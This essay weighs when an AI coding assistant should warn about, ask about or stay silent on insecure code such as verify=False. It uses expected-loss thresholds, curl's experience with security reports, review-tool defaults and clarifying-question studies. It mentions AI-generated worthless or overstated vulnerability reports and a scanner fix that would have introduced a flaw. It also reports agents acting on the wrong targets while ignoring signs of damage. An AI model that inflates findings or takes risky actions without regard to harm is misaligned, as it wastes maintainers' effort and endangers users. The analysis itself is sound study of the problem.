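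The miss in the last row appears later. The assistant deletes `verify=False` because it assumes the setting is an obvious mistake, and the connection then fails because a certificate has expired. The engineer puts the line back to get orders moving, so customers are exposed again and the certificate is still expired.

A toolmaker who adjusts a default in response to complaints will probably drift towards assuming a test, because developers can complain about a false alarm the same day, but customers never hear about a warning the tool didn't give.

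Models also make assumptions about intent without being prompted to. *Leveling Up Secure Code Reviews with Claude Code* (Luke, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude the source of BadWindowsService, a deliberately vulnerable program, after removing the messages that revealed its purpose. Claude still concluded from the number of flaws that they were intentional. It was right, and it listed flaws anyway, but a neglected live service can have just as many, and an assistant that stopped reporting flaws after drawing that conclusion would fail the customers who most needed a warning.

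### The warning threshold

Whether to warn depends on how likely the code is to be live and on what each error costs. Let p be the chance that the code is live. If the assistant says nothing, it pays the cost of a miss whenever the code is live, so silence costs p × (cost of a miss) on average. If it warns, it pays the cost of a false alarm whenever the code isn't live, which averages (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). It should warn when silence is the more expensive of the two:

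p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss does 500 units of harm and a false alarm does 5. These numbers are assumed, as are all the harm figures below. The threshold is then 5/505, or about 1%.

In the earlier example, a path containing `tests` brought the chance of production down to 1 in 21. At those odds, the expected loss is 500/21, or about 24, from staying silent and about 5 from warning. An assistant that assumed the code was a test would be right 20 times out of 21, but staying silent would still be the wrong policy. The estimate of p can be rough, because warning would be the better choice even if the true chance were only a quarter as high.

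The threshold moves a lot when the costs change.

| Situation | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Warn when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment client, short note in a chat | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Payment client, counting only the tenth of the loss that falls on the shop | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| Payment client, and each false alarm makes the developer ignore the next real warning 10% more often | 500 | 55 | 10% |
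| Program that fetches public weather readings | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Payment client, but the warning blocks a release | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The second row shows the threshold when the person who sets the default doesn't bear the losses from a miss. Customers lose as much as before, but the calculation no longer counts their losses, so the threshold is nine times higher.

The third row includes the loss from alert fatigue, the tendency to stop reading warnings after too many false ones. If the next real warning also concerns a flaw worth 500, and the developer is 10 percentage points less likely to act on it, the expected loss is 50, in addition to the 5 for her wasted time.

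Blocking a release requires much stronger justification than leaving a note, so a finding can warrant a sentence in the chat but not a failed build. A tool that can only block or stay silent will handle most uncertain cases badly.

Silence is reasonable when p is tiny or the possible harm is small. For example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has copied `InsecureSkipVerify: true` from a Go `_test.go` file into a live program. The expected harm is then 0.5 from silence and almost 5 from a warning, so the assistant should say nothing. Build evidence can often bring p that low, but a folder name is seldom enough. For an exposed key, p is instead the chance that the key works.

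### What false alarms have cost curl

The developers of curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data, publish the security reports they receive, so the project is a good place to study the harm false alarms do. In April 2025, drdee-hackerone (2025) reported a *Buffer Overflow in curl MQTT Test Server (tests/server/mqttd.c) via Malicious CONNECT Packet*. MQTT is a messaging protocol for small devices, and the server is part of curl's test suite.

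Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, included this report in *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, a public list of 36 worthless submissions that he keeps under his GitHub name, bagder. Another entry concerns private keys and credentials in curl's source repository. The list gives only titles, so it doesn't show whether those keys belonged to the tests.

curl's disclosure policy now rules out reports like the first one. It describes the test code and test servers as insecure and not meant for production, and tells people not to report security problems in them. It also excludes flaws that exist only in debug mode, and scripts that `make install` doesn't install by default. That last exclusion rests on build evidence.

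Bad reports do harm beyond the time maintainers spend rejecting them, and well-written ones take longer to reject, as Stenberg observed in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (daniel.haxx.se). In *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), he considered ending curl's rewards for reports, although this would also put off some highly skilled researchers. The project no longer pays rewards. False alarms can therefore lead to missed flaws even if the maintainers read every report, because the people who find real flaws have less reason to look.

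Invented reports are no longer the main difficulty. Stenberg writes that they have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that curl now gets large numbers of accurate reports that overstate the risk. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email that November. The maintainers sorted them as follows:

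| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of Low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last finding described safe code in curl as a flaw and proposed a change that would have introduced the weakness it described. An assistant could likewise introduce a weakness into a sound replacement for certificate verification if it takes unusual code for a mistake and edits it without asking.

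The threshold formula also works if p is the chance that a claimed vulnerability is real. Here p was 5 in 45, or odds of 1 to 8, so the claims were worth making only if missing a Low flaw is more than eight times as bad as making a mistaken claim. Stenberg doubts they were, and suggests that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. But it would be harsh to count the 36 ordinary bugs as pure waste, since they were real defects and the scanner only overstated their severity.

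Many recent reports to curl seem to come from something like assuming production. Stenberg describes models that combine options in ways nobody is likely to use, then treat the result as a vulnerability. The code is certainly live, but the conditions that make it fail may never arise.

The overload on curl's maintainers now affects its users too. In October 2026 the maintainers began asking people to report Low and Medium severity flaws publicly, so that others could share the work. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix.

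A written policy can help before a report reaches anyone. In *not a security issue* (2026), a developer describes running AI-assisted scanners on curl's code. One scanner found that curl follows a list of form fields with no depth limit, and built a 150,000-line configuration file that crashed the program. It then read curl's policy, noted that an attacker would already need to control the user's configuration or command line, and filed the crash as a quality bug. The developer saw less noise than in comparable runs on projects without a policy, but gives no count. Judging by the 36 ordinary bugs in Anthropic's email, a policy doesn't solve the problem completely.

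### What misses cost

The service that sent those 45 claims also helped find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, CVE-2026-92392. When curl uploads data over HTTP/2, a malicious server can make it use memory it has already released. In principle, the server could run its own code on the user's machine. The conditions for this are so demanding that a crash is much more likely, and curl's team rated the flaw High instead of Critical. A project that had blocked the service over its trivial findings would have kept this flaw too.

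Ami, Moran and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 practitioners about security analysers and took their paper's title from one of the answers, *"False negative - that one is going to kill you"*. The interviewees generally said they wanted fewer misses, even if that meant more false alarms.

In an interview, though, developers can ask for more warnings without having to read them. Luke has to read them, and he stopped relying on Claude for open-ended lists of vulnerabilities because most of the entries were false positives. He now asks it to trace particular paths through the code and judges the risks himself. Both attitudes make sense, and together they suggest that developers stop wanting a tool that finds everything once they have to sort the results.

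### The defaults in review tools

Anthropic's `/security-review`, a command in its coding tool Claude Code, leans towards assuming a test. Its prompt has the model exclude documentation and files used only for tests, report only findings it is more than 80% confident in, and miss some theoretical issues rather than flood the report. Anthropic recommends that teams adjust the filters to their needs and run the matching GitHub action on every repository with production code.

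Excluding code "used only for tests" is better than excluding code by path, because it keeps the shop's `test/client.go`, which the payment service imports, in scope. But the model has to look for callers to know that the file is in use. Taken literally, the exclusion would also hide a working payment key in `client_test.go`.

Excluding documentation shifts the harm furthest, from the company that publishes a tutorial to the users of any program that readers paste the tutorial's code into.

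If the 80% were a warning threshold in the sense above, it would imply that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Nobody would accept that for a payment client. Anthropic more likely meant it as a test of whether the flaw is real, but a single number mixes whether the setting is insecure with whether the code is live. Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to `verify=False` disabling the check and a 50% probability to the code being live. If it multiplies the two, it gets just under 50% and drops the finding, even though the harm of staying silent would be 250 on the stipulated figures.

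Luke's instructions to Claude avoid this loss by keeping the finding in the report at every confidence level. Luke tells Claude to rate its confidence high when there is direct evidence in the code, medium when the conclusion depends on unseen code, and low when missing context makes it speculative.

Anthropic made a different choice in its security-guidance plugin, which reviews Claude's changes as it works. According to Anthropic, a project can add its own rules, but a rule to ignore some class of vulnerability doesn't suppress those findings. A low threshold for warning may explain this. The plugin sends its findings to Claude, which deals with them in the same session, so a false alarm mostly uses extra computation instead of a developer's attention. That makes it reasonable to warn at a very low p, although a false alarm can still do harm if it leads Claude to "repair" a setting that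 a test needs.

A third Anthropic product, Claude Security, scans whole repositories and asks users for the missing facts: how the code is deployed, who can reach it and which risks they have accepted. Claude uses this description to decide what to flag and how to rate it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, Claude first writes the description from the code and so can miss deployment context. Findings that a user dismisses don't reappear in later scans, so a team that dismisses a flaw because the program is only a prototype should reopen the finding before launch.

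Anthropic also requires its reviewing agents to write a proof that each finding is valid, as Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. The share of proposed changes that get substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54% as its engineers gained confidence in the results. But Anthropic estimates that its automated checks would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Proof is also less useful for establishing whether code is deployed than for establishing that a flaw exists.

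AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets developers choose the default for themselves. Its Security Agent reviews pull requests on GitHub and reads a file called `filtering.md`, which can have two sections, as described in AWS's *Review code security findings in GitHub pull requests*:

```
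## Code Review

### IgnorePatterns

/tests/**

### ContextHints

- The proxy on this machine verifies the payment provider.
```

The agent skips every file that matches an ignore pattern. It applies the context hints only after its first analysis, to filter out findings that don't fit the project. A hint is therefore safer, because the agent can weigh the reason it gives against a particular finding, while a pattern also hides any matching file added later. Hints are still risky, because models tend to accept reassuring claims without checking them, as Liu and Gao found, and AWS doesn't promise that the agent checks a hint against the code.

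AWS also sensibly has the agent read `filtering.md` from the repository's main branch, so a contributor can't hide a flaw by adding an exclusion in the pull request that introduces it.

According to Mondoo's *File Filtering*, the production scope of its scanner hides ordinary findings in test files but always shows secrets, on the grounds that a leaked credential is equally compromised wherever it was committed. Checkmarx lists file-name rules that exclude unit tests such as `my_test.cs`. That name resembles Go's convention for test files, but the C# compiler doesn't treat such files differently, so the file may well be part of the live program.

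Fluid Attacks' *File exclusion* advises against excluding anything, because an exclusion can hide a dangerous flaw. If a team excludes a file anyway, the company's review assistant won't report a vulnerable line in it, even one that a pull request has just added. One of the example patterns is `test/fixtures/*`, and a developer might leave a real customer's record in that directory.

### When nobody knows the exposure

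Vulnerability managers have faced the same question for longer and have documented an answer in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method for deciding how urgently to deal with a flaw. An analyst works through a series of decision points to reach an action, such as deferring or scheduling the repair.

One of these points is how exposed the system is. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, defines three values in *System Exposure*: "small" for local programs and tightly controlled networks, "controlled" for networked services with some restrictions, and "open" for the internet and similar networks. CERT/CC tells organisations that don't know their exposure to assume it is open.

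CERT/CC reasons that an organisation in this position doesn't know where its devices are or how anyone controls them, and that this ignorance is itself a bad sign. The argument doesn't carry over directly to an assistant, which may be ignorant only because someone pasted eight lines into a chat. The developer may know where the code runs, which is one reason to ask her. If she runs the service and doesn't know either, CERT/CC's argument applies in full.

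Assuming the worst also does less harm in SSVC than it would in a review tool, because exposure is only one of several decision points. A flaw with unknown exposure can still get a low priority. When a tool skips a file because of its name, however, that guess alone determines the outcome.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has its own version of SSVC with no "unknown" value, and its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption instead. If that means the most likely one, an assistant following the same rule would assume the file in `tests/` is a test and give no warning, even though a warning is still worthwhile when a test is twenty times more likely than production. Analysts would need to consider the consequences as well, which the phrase "most reasonable" allows.

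CERT/CC adds a practical observation about flaws in parts of a library that a product never uses. Suppliers often find it cheaper to update the library than to explain to customers why the flaw can't affect them. The same is often true of `verify=False`. In Requests, a developer can give the path of a certificate file in place of `False`:

```python
requests.post(url, json=order, headers=auth, verify="certs/test-server.pem")
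```

The test still reaches its local server with verification on. Making this change may take less time than finding out whether the code is live. If someone later copies the line into the payment client, the connection to the real provider will fail immediately, and somebody will have to fix it before any customer sends an order.

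## When should the assistant ask the developer?

An assistant that finds `verify=False` and can't tell where the code runs has four choices. It can look further in the repository. It can ask the developer and wait for a reply. It can carry on with the task and give a conditional warning that states when the flaw matters. Or it can assume where the code runs and either warn outright or say nothing.

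The assistant should nearly always look further first, because a search takes none of the developer's time. She would be right to be annoyed by a question that one search for `test.NewClient()` could have answered. But some facts aren't in any file, such as whether a customer already has the link to a prototype, or whether anyone still needs an insecure option. The assistant then has to choose among the other three options, based mostly on how useful her answer would be.

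### When to act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when a program should act by itself, ask the user or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that analysed the email a user had open and offered to add a meeting to her calendar. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability p that she wanted this.

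Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. There are four outcomes, because LookOut either acts or waits, and the user either wants the help or doesn't. The expected utilities are:

act: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

wait: p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Plotted against p, these are two straight lines that cross at a threshold. LookOut should act when p is above the threshold and wait when it is below. If "act" means warning about `verify=False` and "wanted" means the code is live, this is the same as the earlier warning threshold.

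Horvitz then added a third line for asking. A needless question usually bothers the user less than a needless action. But if she wants the meeting in her calendar, it is better for LookOut to add it without asking. Asking is therefore usually best in the middle of the range, so LookOut has two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold is lower.

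Silence is more dangerous in security than in scheduling. A LookOut user who got no help could click an icon and start the program herself, but a developer who gets no warning has no reason to ask for one. Horvitz also counted only the value to the user, which would leave out the shop's customers.

### What a question is worth

We keep the stipulated penalties of 500 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, and add a penalty of 2 for asking a question, which covers the interruption and the short wait. We assume for now that the developer always answers, and always correctly. The assistant then makes neither error, so the total penalty for asking is 2 however likely the code is to be live.

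| Chance that the code is live | Say nothing | Warn | Ask | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2 | Say nothing |
| 1% | 5.0 | 4.95 | 2 | Ask |
| 30% | 150 | 3.5 | 2 | Ask |
| 60% | 300 | 2.0 | 2 | Warn or ask |
| 95% | 475 | 0.25 | 2 | Warn |

When the chance is 30%, the best guess is to warn. The expected loss is 3.5, because seven in ten such warnings are false alarms, and asking reduces it by 1.5. The best guess has an expected loss of only 0.25 at 95% and 0.5 at 0.1%, so in both cases asking would add more loss than it prevents. With these figures, asking is better than guessing when the chance is between 0.4% and 60%.

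The developer's answer is most valuable at a probability of about 1%, where warning and staying silent are equally bad guesses. Either guess has an expected loss of just under 5 at this point, so asking is never worthwhile here if it causes a loss of more than 5. An agent that works overnight could easily lose that much by waiting hours for a reply.

Asking is much more useful when both errors would do serious harm. Suppose the developer tells an agent to clean up a server, and it finds a database called `customers_test` that a live service might be using. Deleting a live database does 500 units of harm, and leaving behind a forgotten copy of real customer data, like Digi's, does 50. If there is a 30% chance that the database is live, the expected harm is 150 from deleting it and 35 from leaving it. The harm from asking is still 2, so asking is better even at a 95% chance, when the expected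 harm from leaving the database alone is 2.5.

### When she doesn't know, or is wrong

If the developer doesn't know where the code runs, asking her adds 2 to the loss and the assistant still has only its best guess. At p = 0.3, with a one in five chance that she doesn't know, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 0.2 × 3.5, or 2.7, which is still less than the 3.5 from guessing without asking. Asking is better than guessing as long as she knows the answer more than 57% of the time.

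Wrong answers do more damage. If the developer always recognises a test but calls live code a test 1 time in 100, and the assistant believes her, the extra misses add 0.3 × 0.01 × 500 = 1.5 to the expected loss. That cancels the whole benefit of asking.

If the developer calls live code a test more than about 2.3% of the time, the assistant gains nothing by asking her. Even after she says "it's a test", the chance that the code is live is still above the 1% warning threshold, so the assistant should warn her whatever she answers.

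A developer could easily be wrong that often, because people use the word "test" loosely. She may also not know that the payment service imports her helper. The assistant can reduce the risk by asking for a fact she can look up, such as the value of `API_URL` on the deployed server. That is harder to get wrong than a judgement about whether the code is "production".

### Which questions help coding agents?

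Researchers usually study clarifying questions by removing facts from a programming task and letting the agent ask a simulated user for them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used this method to test which missing facts matter. They took 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from open-source Python projects, and had GPT-5 write three incomplete versions of each. On a sample of 700, an agent solved 43.8% of the tasks with the full issue and 23.7% with the incomplete one.

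They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Details of the error scored highest, at 0.183 on their scale, followed by guidance on how to write the fix (0.098) and a description of the correct behaviour (0.057). The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is only a rough guide.

The category closest to deployment status is "version/environment", which covers software versions, operating systems and configuration flags, but not whether the program has users. It was missing from only 3% of the 112 vaguest issues, but it ranked third of six in importance.

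Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that the questions users could answer tended to be about something concrete that they could copy or look up, like an error trace or a Python version. The questions they couldn't answer were often about the program's internals, such as the order in which its middleware runs. Asking more questions didn't steadily raise the success rate, perhaps because users could answer a smaller share of the extra ones.

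The researchers used these findings to train a small model, CLARITI, to write questions. On 250 incomplete issues, the agent solved 22.4% without asking questions and 41.6% when given the full issue. It solved 36.8% with an average of 3.0 questions from CLARITI, and 35.6% with an average of 5.1 from GPT-5. When the researchers removed the training reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely higher than without questions.

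But their measure of answerability doesn't suit questions about deployment status well. A question counted as answerable if the full issue contained the answer, and developers rarely write in an issue who uses the program. "Do customers use this?" would usually have counted as unanswerable, although many developers could answer it at once.

Dividing the work between two agents improved results in *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026). One agent judged whether important information was missing, and the other wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on incomplete versions of SWE-bench Verified, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. The pair asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

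In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured how efficiently eleven coding agents ask clarifying questions. They made 2,250 vague tasks from 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement, or replacing a precise word with a vague one. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements in an average of 1.5 turns. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in 2.4 turns, partly because it tended to ask one question, wait for the reply, and only then identify the next question. The instructions encouraged every agent to ask, so the agents would probably ask less in ordinary use.

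Vague words caused the most trouble. GPT-4o solved 89% of the tasks after clarification, about 10% when the goal or a requirement was missing, and only 6.7% when a vague word had replaced a precise one. The low scores are unsurprising because reviewers had checked that nobody could solve the vague tasks without making assumptions. Still, an assistant may have similar trouble with "it's just a test", because nothing in the sentence seems to be missing.

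### Does the answer change anything?

A question is useful only if the answer changes what the assistant does. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to filter questions. It first drops any question that is irrelevant or that the task description already answers. For each remaining question, a model writes two plausible answers and three programs for each answer. CONTRA runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two answers reliably lead to different outputs on at least one input.

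Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA with four models on 419 vague tasks and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task. Each vague task came with a list of the questions it needed. They compared CONTRA with a model that decides for itself when to ask, with Edwards and Schuster's method, and with ClarifyGPT, which asks when several programs for the same task behave differently.

| Method | Share of questions asked that were needed | Share of needed questions asked |
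|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 42% | 19% |
| Ask or Assume | 33% | 24% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

Even CONTRA missed most of the needed questions, and better questions did little to improve the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the programs passed their tests after CONTRA's questions, compared with 62.5% when the model decided for itself.

In a separate comparison where every tool used the model Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code asked 6% of the needed questions and CONTRA asked 21%. Both asked something on 5% of the complete tasks. OpenHands asked 8% of the needed questions but interrupted the user on 32.5% of the complete tasks, so a tool that asks often does not necessarily ask the right questions.

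CONTRA's filter would also need changes to handle security questions. A payment client that verifies certificates and one that doesn't will produce the same output as long as the real server answers. Unless one of the test inputs includes an impostor server with a false certificate, the filter would find no difference and drop the question.

### Understanding the answer

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested longer jobs with newer models. They based 100 tasks on software projects from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client with no limit, but then had to build the software without further help. It succeeded only if the software passed every test.

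| Model | No questions | After questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The questions helped enormously, but left a large gap. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking.

The researchers also tested whether each agent had understood the client. Of the requirements that the client fully disclosed in reply to their questions, agents got 2.8% to 6.4% wrong, depending on the model. Misunderstanding a correct answer can do the same damage as receiving a wrong one, and in the example above an error rate of 2.3% was enough to make a question worthless. The rate is probably lower for "Is this service live?", which is much simpler than most of the requirements in these projects.

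None of these five studies set out to test whether agents ask about deployment status, or whether they ask more when a security mistake would do more harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) comes closer, testing five configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of operations tasks based on real incidents. The researchers varied how clear the request was, how clearly it identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

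Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, while signs of greater potential damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour. This is worrying because the potential damage largely determines how useful it is to ask. An agent that treats a scratch database and a customer database alike will ask too often about the first or too rarely about the second. *AM-Bench* (2026), another set of incomplete tasks, includes some with protected information or restricted actions, but uses them to test whether agents obey the task's limits.

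### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Its 27 October 2025 edition gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This agrees with the calculation above, in which an assumption matters only if an action depends on it.

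*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists two relevant guidelines from the spec's February 2025 edition: highlighting possible misalignments, and stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate. The first presumably covers a developer who wants a safe payment service but asks only for a certificate error to go away. OpenAI lets context override its guidelines, so a company running an unattended agent could tell it not to ask.

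Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one the user asked about, but not necessarily fix them. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, it should try to avoid waiting for a person, for example by asking a question and working on something else in the meantime, or by making choices that are clear and reversible. According to the constitution, a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

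Both companies' guidance supports mentioning `verify=False` to a developer who asked only why a request was slow. Neither company sets a numerical threshold for how likely or serious a problem must be before the assistant should stop and ask.

### Question or conditional warning?

A conditional warning often burdens the developer less than a question, since she can read it and move on. Suppose that burden counts as a loss of 1. At a 30% chance that the code is live, this is lower than the expected loss of 2 for a question or 3.5 for an outright warning, provided she reads the conditional warning and knows whether the condition applies. If she overlooks it in live code 1 time in 100, the misses add 1.5, and the total of 2.5 exceeds the loss from a question she answers correctly. A question also stops the work until she replies, so the assistant at least knows that she has seen it.

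The clearest case for asking is an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, revoking a key that the live service still uses, or overwriting the only copy of a certificate. The strongest objection to asking is that people stop reading requests for confirmation. A developer who has approved forty harmless commands may approve the next one without noticing that it deletes customer records. An agent can ask less often by making its actions reversible, for instance by backing up a file before replacing it, and save its questions for steps that nobody can undo.

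The assistant should also ask when the answer changes the fix. If users need an `--insecure` option, the assistant should keep it and make sure it is off by default. If the option is left over from debugging, the assistant should delete it. The best argument against asking is that one fix often works for every answer. For example, a setting for the certificate file lets a test trust its own server while the live service uses the normal certificate authorities. Horvitz similarly wrote that a program may do better to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't find a date in an email, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month instead of inventing an appointment. The assistant should still ask about the `--insecure` option, because no single fix suits both answers.

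A quick fix favours a conditional warning over a question. If the developer can restore certificate verification in a minute, she has little reason to discuss where the code will run before doing so. But orders will stop if the provider's certificate still fails the check, so if the assistant can't safely test the connection first, it should propose the change and leave the developer to apply it.

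A conditional warning also makes sense when no one is there to answer, as when an agent runs overnight. LookOut let an unanswered question disappear after a while, which did little harm because the user could still open her calendar. An unanswered security question should instead become a conditional warning where somebody must look before release, such as in the pull request description, because otherwise the warning might go unread too. The agent can finish the rest of the task, but it shouldn't deploy the code itself if that would expose customers.

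When the developer is present, the assistant should usually ask early. In the real conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients often added requirements after their first request, and on average 69% of these additions came in the first quarter of the conversation. If the assistant discovers the insecure setting later, it can continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer and ask its remaining questions in one message.

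An agent that proceeds without asking should report what it assumed, but it may leave out a lot. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code in which a second model reviews the request and the finished changes without reading the agent's report. In 40 tasks, the plugin found 262 decisions, including 116 that the agent had not reported. In one demonstration, the reporting step took 90 seconds and cost $0.17.

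## How should a warning be worded when the context is unknown?

When an assistant can't tell where code runs, it should separate what it has seen from what it is guessing. A conditional warning needs five parts, which the table shows for the order line with `verify=False` in a file whose role the assistant can't determine.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| The fact seen in the code | `verify=False` turns off certificate verification for this request. |
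| The condition under which it matters | If `url` can point to a server outside your own machine, |
| The consequence | someone on the network path could read the key in `auth`, change the order and forge the reply. |
| The fix | Delete `verify=False`. If the server has a self-signed certificate, pass the path of that certificate instead. |
| What the assistant couldn't see | I can't see where `url` gets its value. |

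The condition is the hardest part to write. "If this is production code" is ambiguous because people disagree about what counts as production. It also leaves out the café prototype, which sends a working key over a shared network. A condition about `url` covers that case, and the developer can look up the answer. "If security matters to you" is too broad, since it applies to everybody and gives the developer nothing to check.

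The assistant should also say specifically what it couldn't see, because "I don't have the full context" is true of almost every reply. If the assistant names `url`, the developer knows which value to trace, and she may notice that she forgot to share a file.

A warning should use words like "might" only for what is uncertain. The assistant knows that `verify=False` disables certificate verification, so "this might disable verification" makes a plain fact sound doubtful. The assistant can often recommend the fix unconditionally too, since verification does no harm in a test that trusts its own server's certificate.

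### Severity and confidence

If an assistant calls a finding "medium", the developer can't tell whether the assistant is sure of a moderate flaw or unsure about a grave one. Suppose one flaw will certainly do 250 units of harm, and another has a 50% chance of being in live code, where it would do 500. The expected harm is 250 in both cases, but the developer should respond differently. She can plan a repair for the first flaw, but she can spend a minute checking `url` for the second and may find that it is urgent or that it doesn't matter.

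The assistant should therefore give severity and confidence in separate statements, and split its confidence in the flaw from its confidence in the context:

> This is high severity if `url` can point outside this machine and the key is real. I am certain that verification is off, but I have no evidence about `url` or the key.

A report format that asks for a severity can lead a tool to guess one. In *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, Mamede, Campos and colleagues (2025) designed a standard layout for warnings and a program that checks whether a report follows it. The layout includes a severity in the header, and the checker flags reports that omit it. But they also write that severity is hard for tools to assess automatically, because it depends on the surrounding code and the environment, and that their standard doesn't strictly require it. An assistant that must fill in such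 a field can write "depends on `url`" if the format allows it. If the format accepts only fixed labels, the assistant should state the condition in the first sentence of the description.

The same layout has a better place for context. It includes the configuration and assumptions behind a finding, when available, alongside a description of how data moves through the program.

### Security Hotspots

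SonarSource, which makes the SonarQube code analyser, uses separate categories for flaws and possible flaws. Its *Managing Security Hotspots* explains that a "vulnerability" is a problem that affects the application's security and needs fixing immediately. A "Security Hotspot" is a sensitive piece of code that may be perfectly safe, and a developer has to review it to find out.

SonarSource's example is a cookie without the "secure" flag, which stops a browser from sending the cookie over an unencrypted connection. The missing flag may not matter much, because HTTPS is the main protection and the flag is only a backup. The developer may also want the browser to send the cookie everywhere, for instance if it is used for tracking.

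SonarQube presents each Hotspot with an explanation of the risk, a list of questions headed "Ask Yourself Whether", and advice on fixing the code. The developer then chooses a status. "Acknowledged" means she accepts there is a risk but hasn't dealt with it yet, "Fixed" means she has changed the code, and "Safe" means no change is necessary. A Hotspot that nobody has assessed stays at "To review".

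SonarSource doesn't treat disabled certificate checks this way. In SonarSource's *Go static code analysis*, a list of 70 rules, 14 are Hotspots and 20 are vulnerabilities, and the certificate rule is among the vulnerabilities. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Certificate validation confirms that a system is the one it claims to be.
2. A client that skips it can't confirm who is at the other end of the connection.
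3. An attacker can therefore set up a false server, such as an imitation of a bank's, and collect whatever the client sends.
4. The attacker can also alter data on the way, from small changes to inserted malware, without the client noticing.
5. How bad this is depends on the data and the system.

The last step, not the category, makes the severity conditional. The debug rule in the same list is a Hotspot. Its title, "Delivering code in production with debug features activated is security-sensitive", includes the condition, so a developer can tell from the title alone when the rule matters.

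An assistant can write its own questions for `verify=False` in the Hotspot style:

- Can `url` ever point to a server outside this machine?
- Does anything else verify that server, such as a local proxy?
- Does `auth` hold a key that works, or `order` a real person's details?
- Would the program act on a forged reply?

If the traffic can leave the machine and nothing else verifies the server, the developer should turn verification back on. How urgent that is depends on the key, the data and how the reply is used. The assistant can include one or two of these points as questions in a warning and carry on working, because the developer answers them for herself.

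SonarSource says it is gradually turning Hotspots into vulnerabilities to simplify the classification of findings. This may be because a list of questions takes longer to deal with than a verdict. The change makes reports easier to sort, but it removes the category for code that someone must review before deciding whether to fix it. An assistant that writes in sentences can avoid this tradeoff by stating, in about a dozen words, the condition its verdict depends on.

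### What developers do with warnings

Developers will probably act on a clear warning. *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) tested warnings built into PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, on 53 developers. When a program used a weak method, the library printed the cause, the file and line, the possible harm and a secure code sample. It also explained how to turn the warning off and linked to further reading.

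In a small sample, developers repaired 8 of the 11 insecure solutions that triggered a warning. Only 1 of 22 comparable solutions by developers who used the ordinary library became secure.

The experiment gives less guidance about unknown context. The researchers had told all participants that the program's users might work in dangerous places and have their devices seized, so a plain, unconditional warning suited the task. Gorski and colleagues also argue that a warning about a weak method is correct even if the developer chose it deliberately, for example to support an old system. That is right about intent, but the same weak method puts nobody at risk in a test with invented data, and their design cannot allow for that.

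The wording of the explanation matters too. In *Security Notifications in Static Analysis Tools*, Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021) showed 132 participants four flawed pieces of Java and asked them to pick the correct fix from a list. One group saw SpotBugs's explanation, another saw SonarQube's, and a control group learned only which line was vulnerable. The SpotBugs text raised the odds of a correct answer by about 84%, while the result for SonarQube was inconclusive. Even with the SpotBugs text, 67% of participants got at least one answer wrong.

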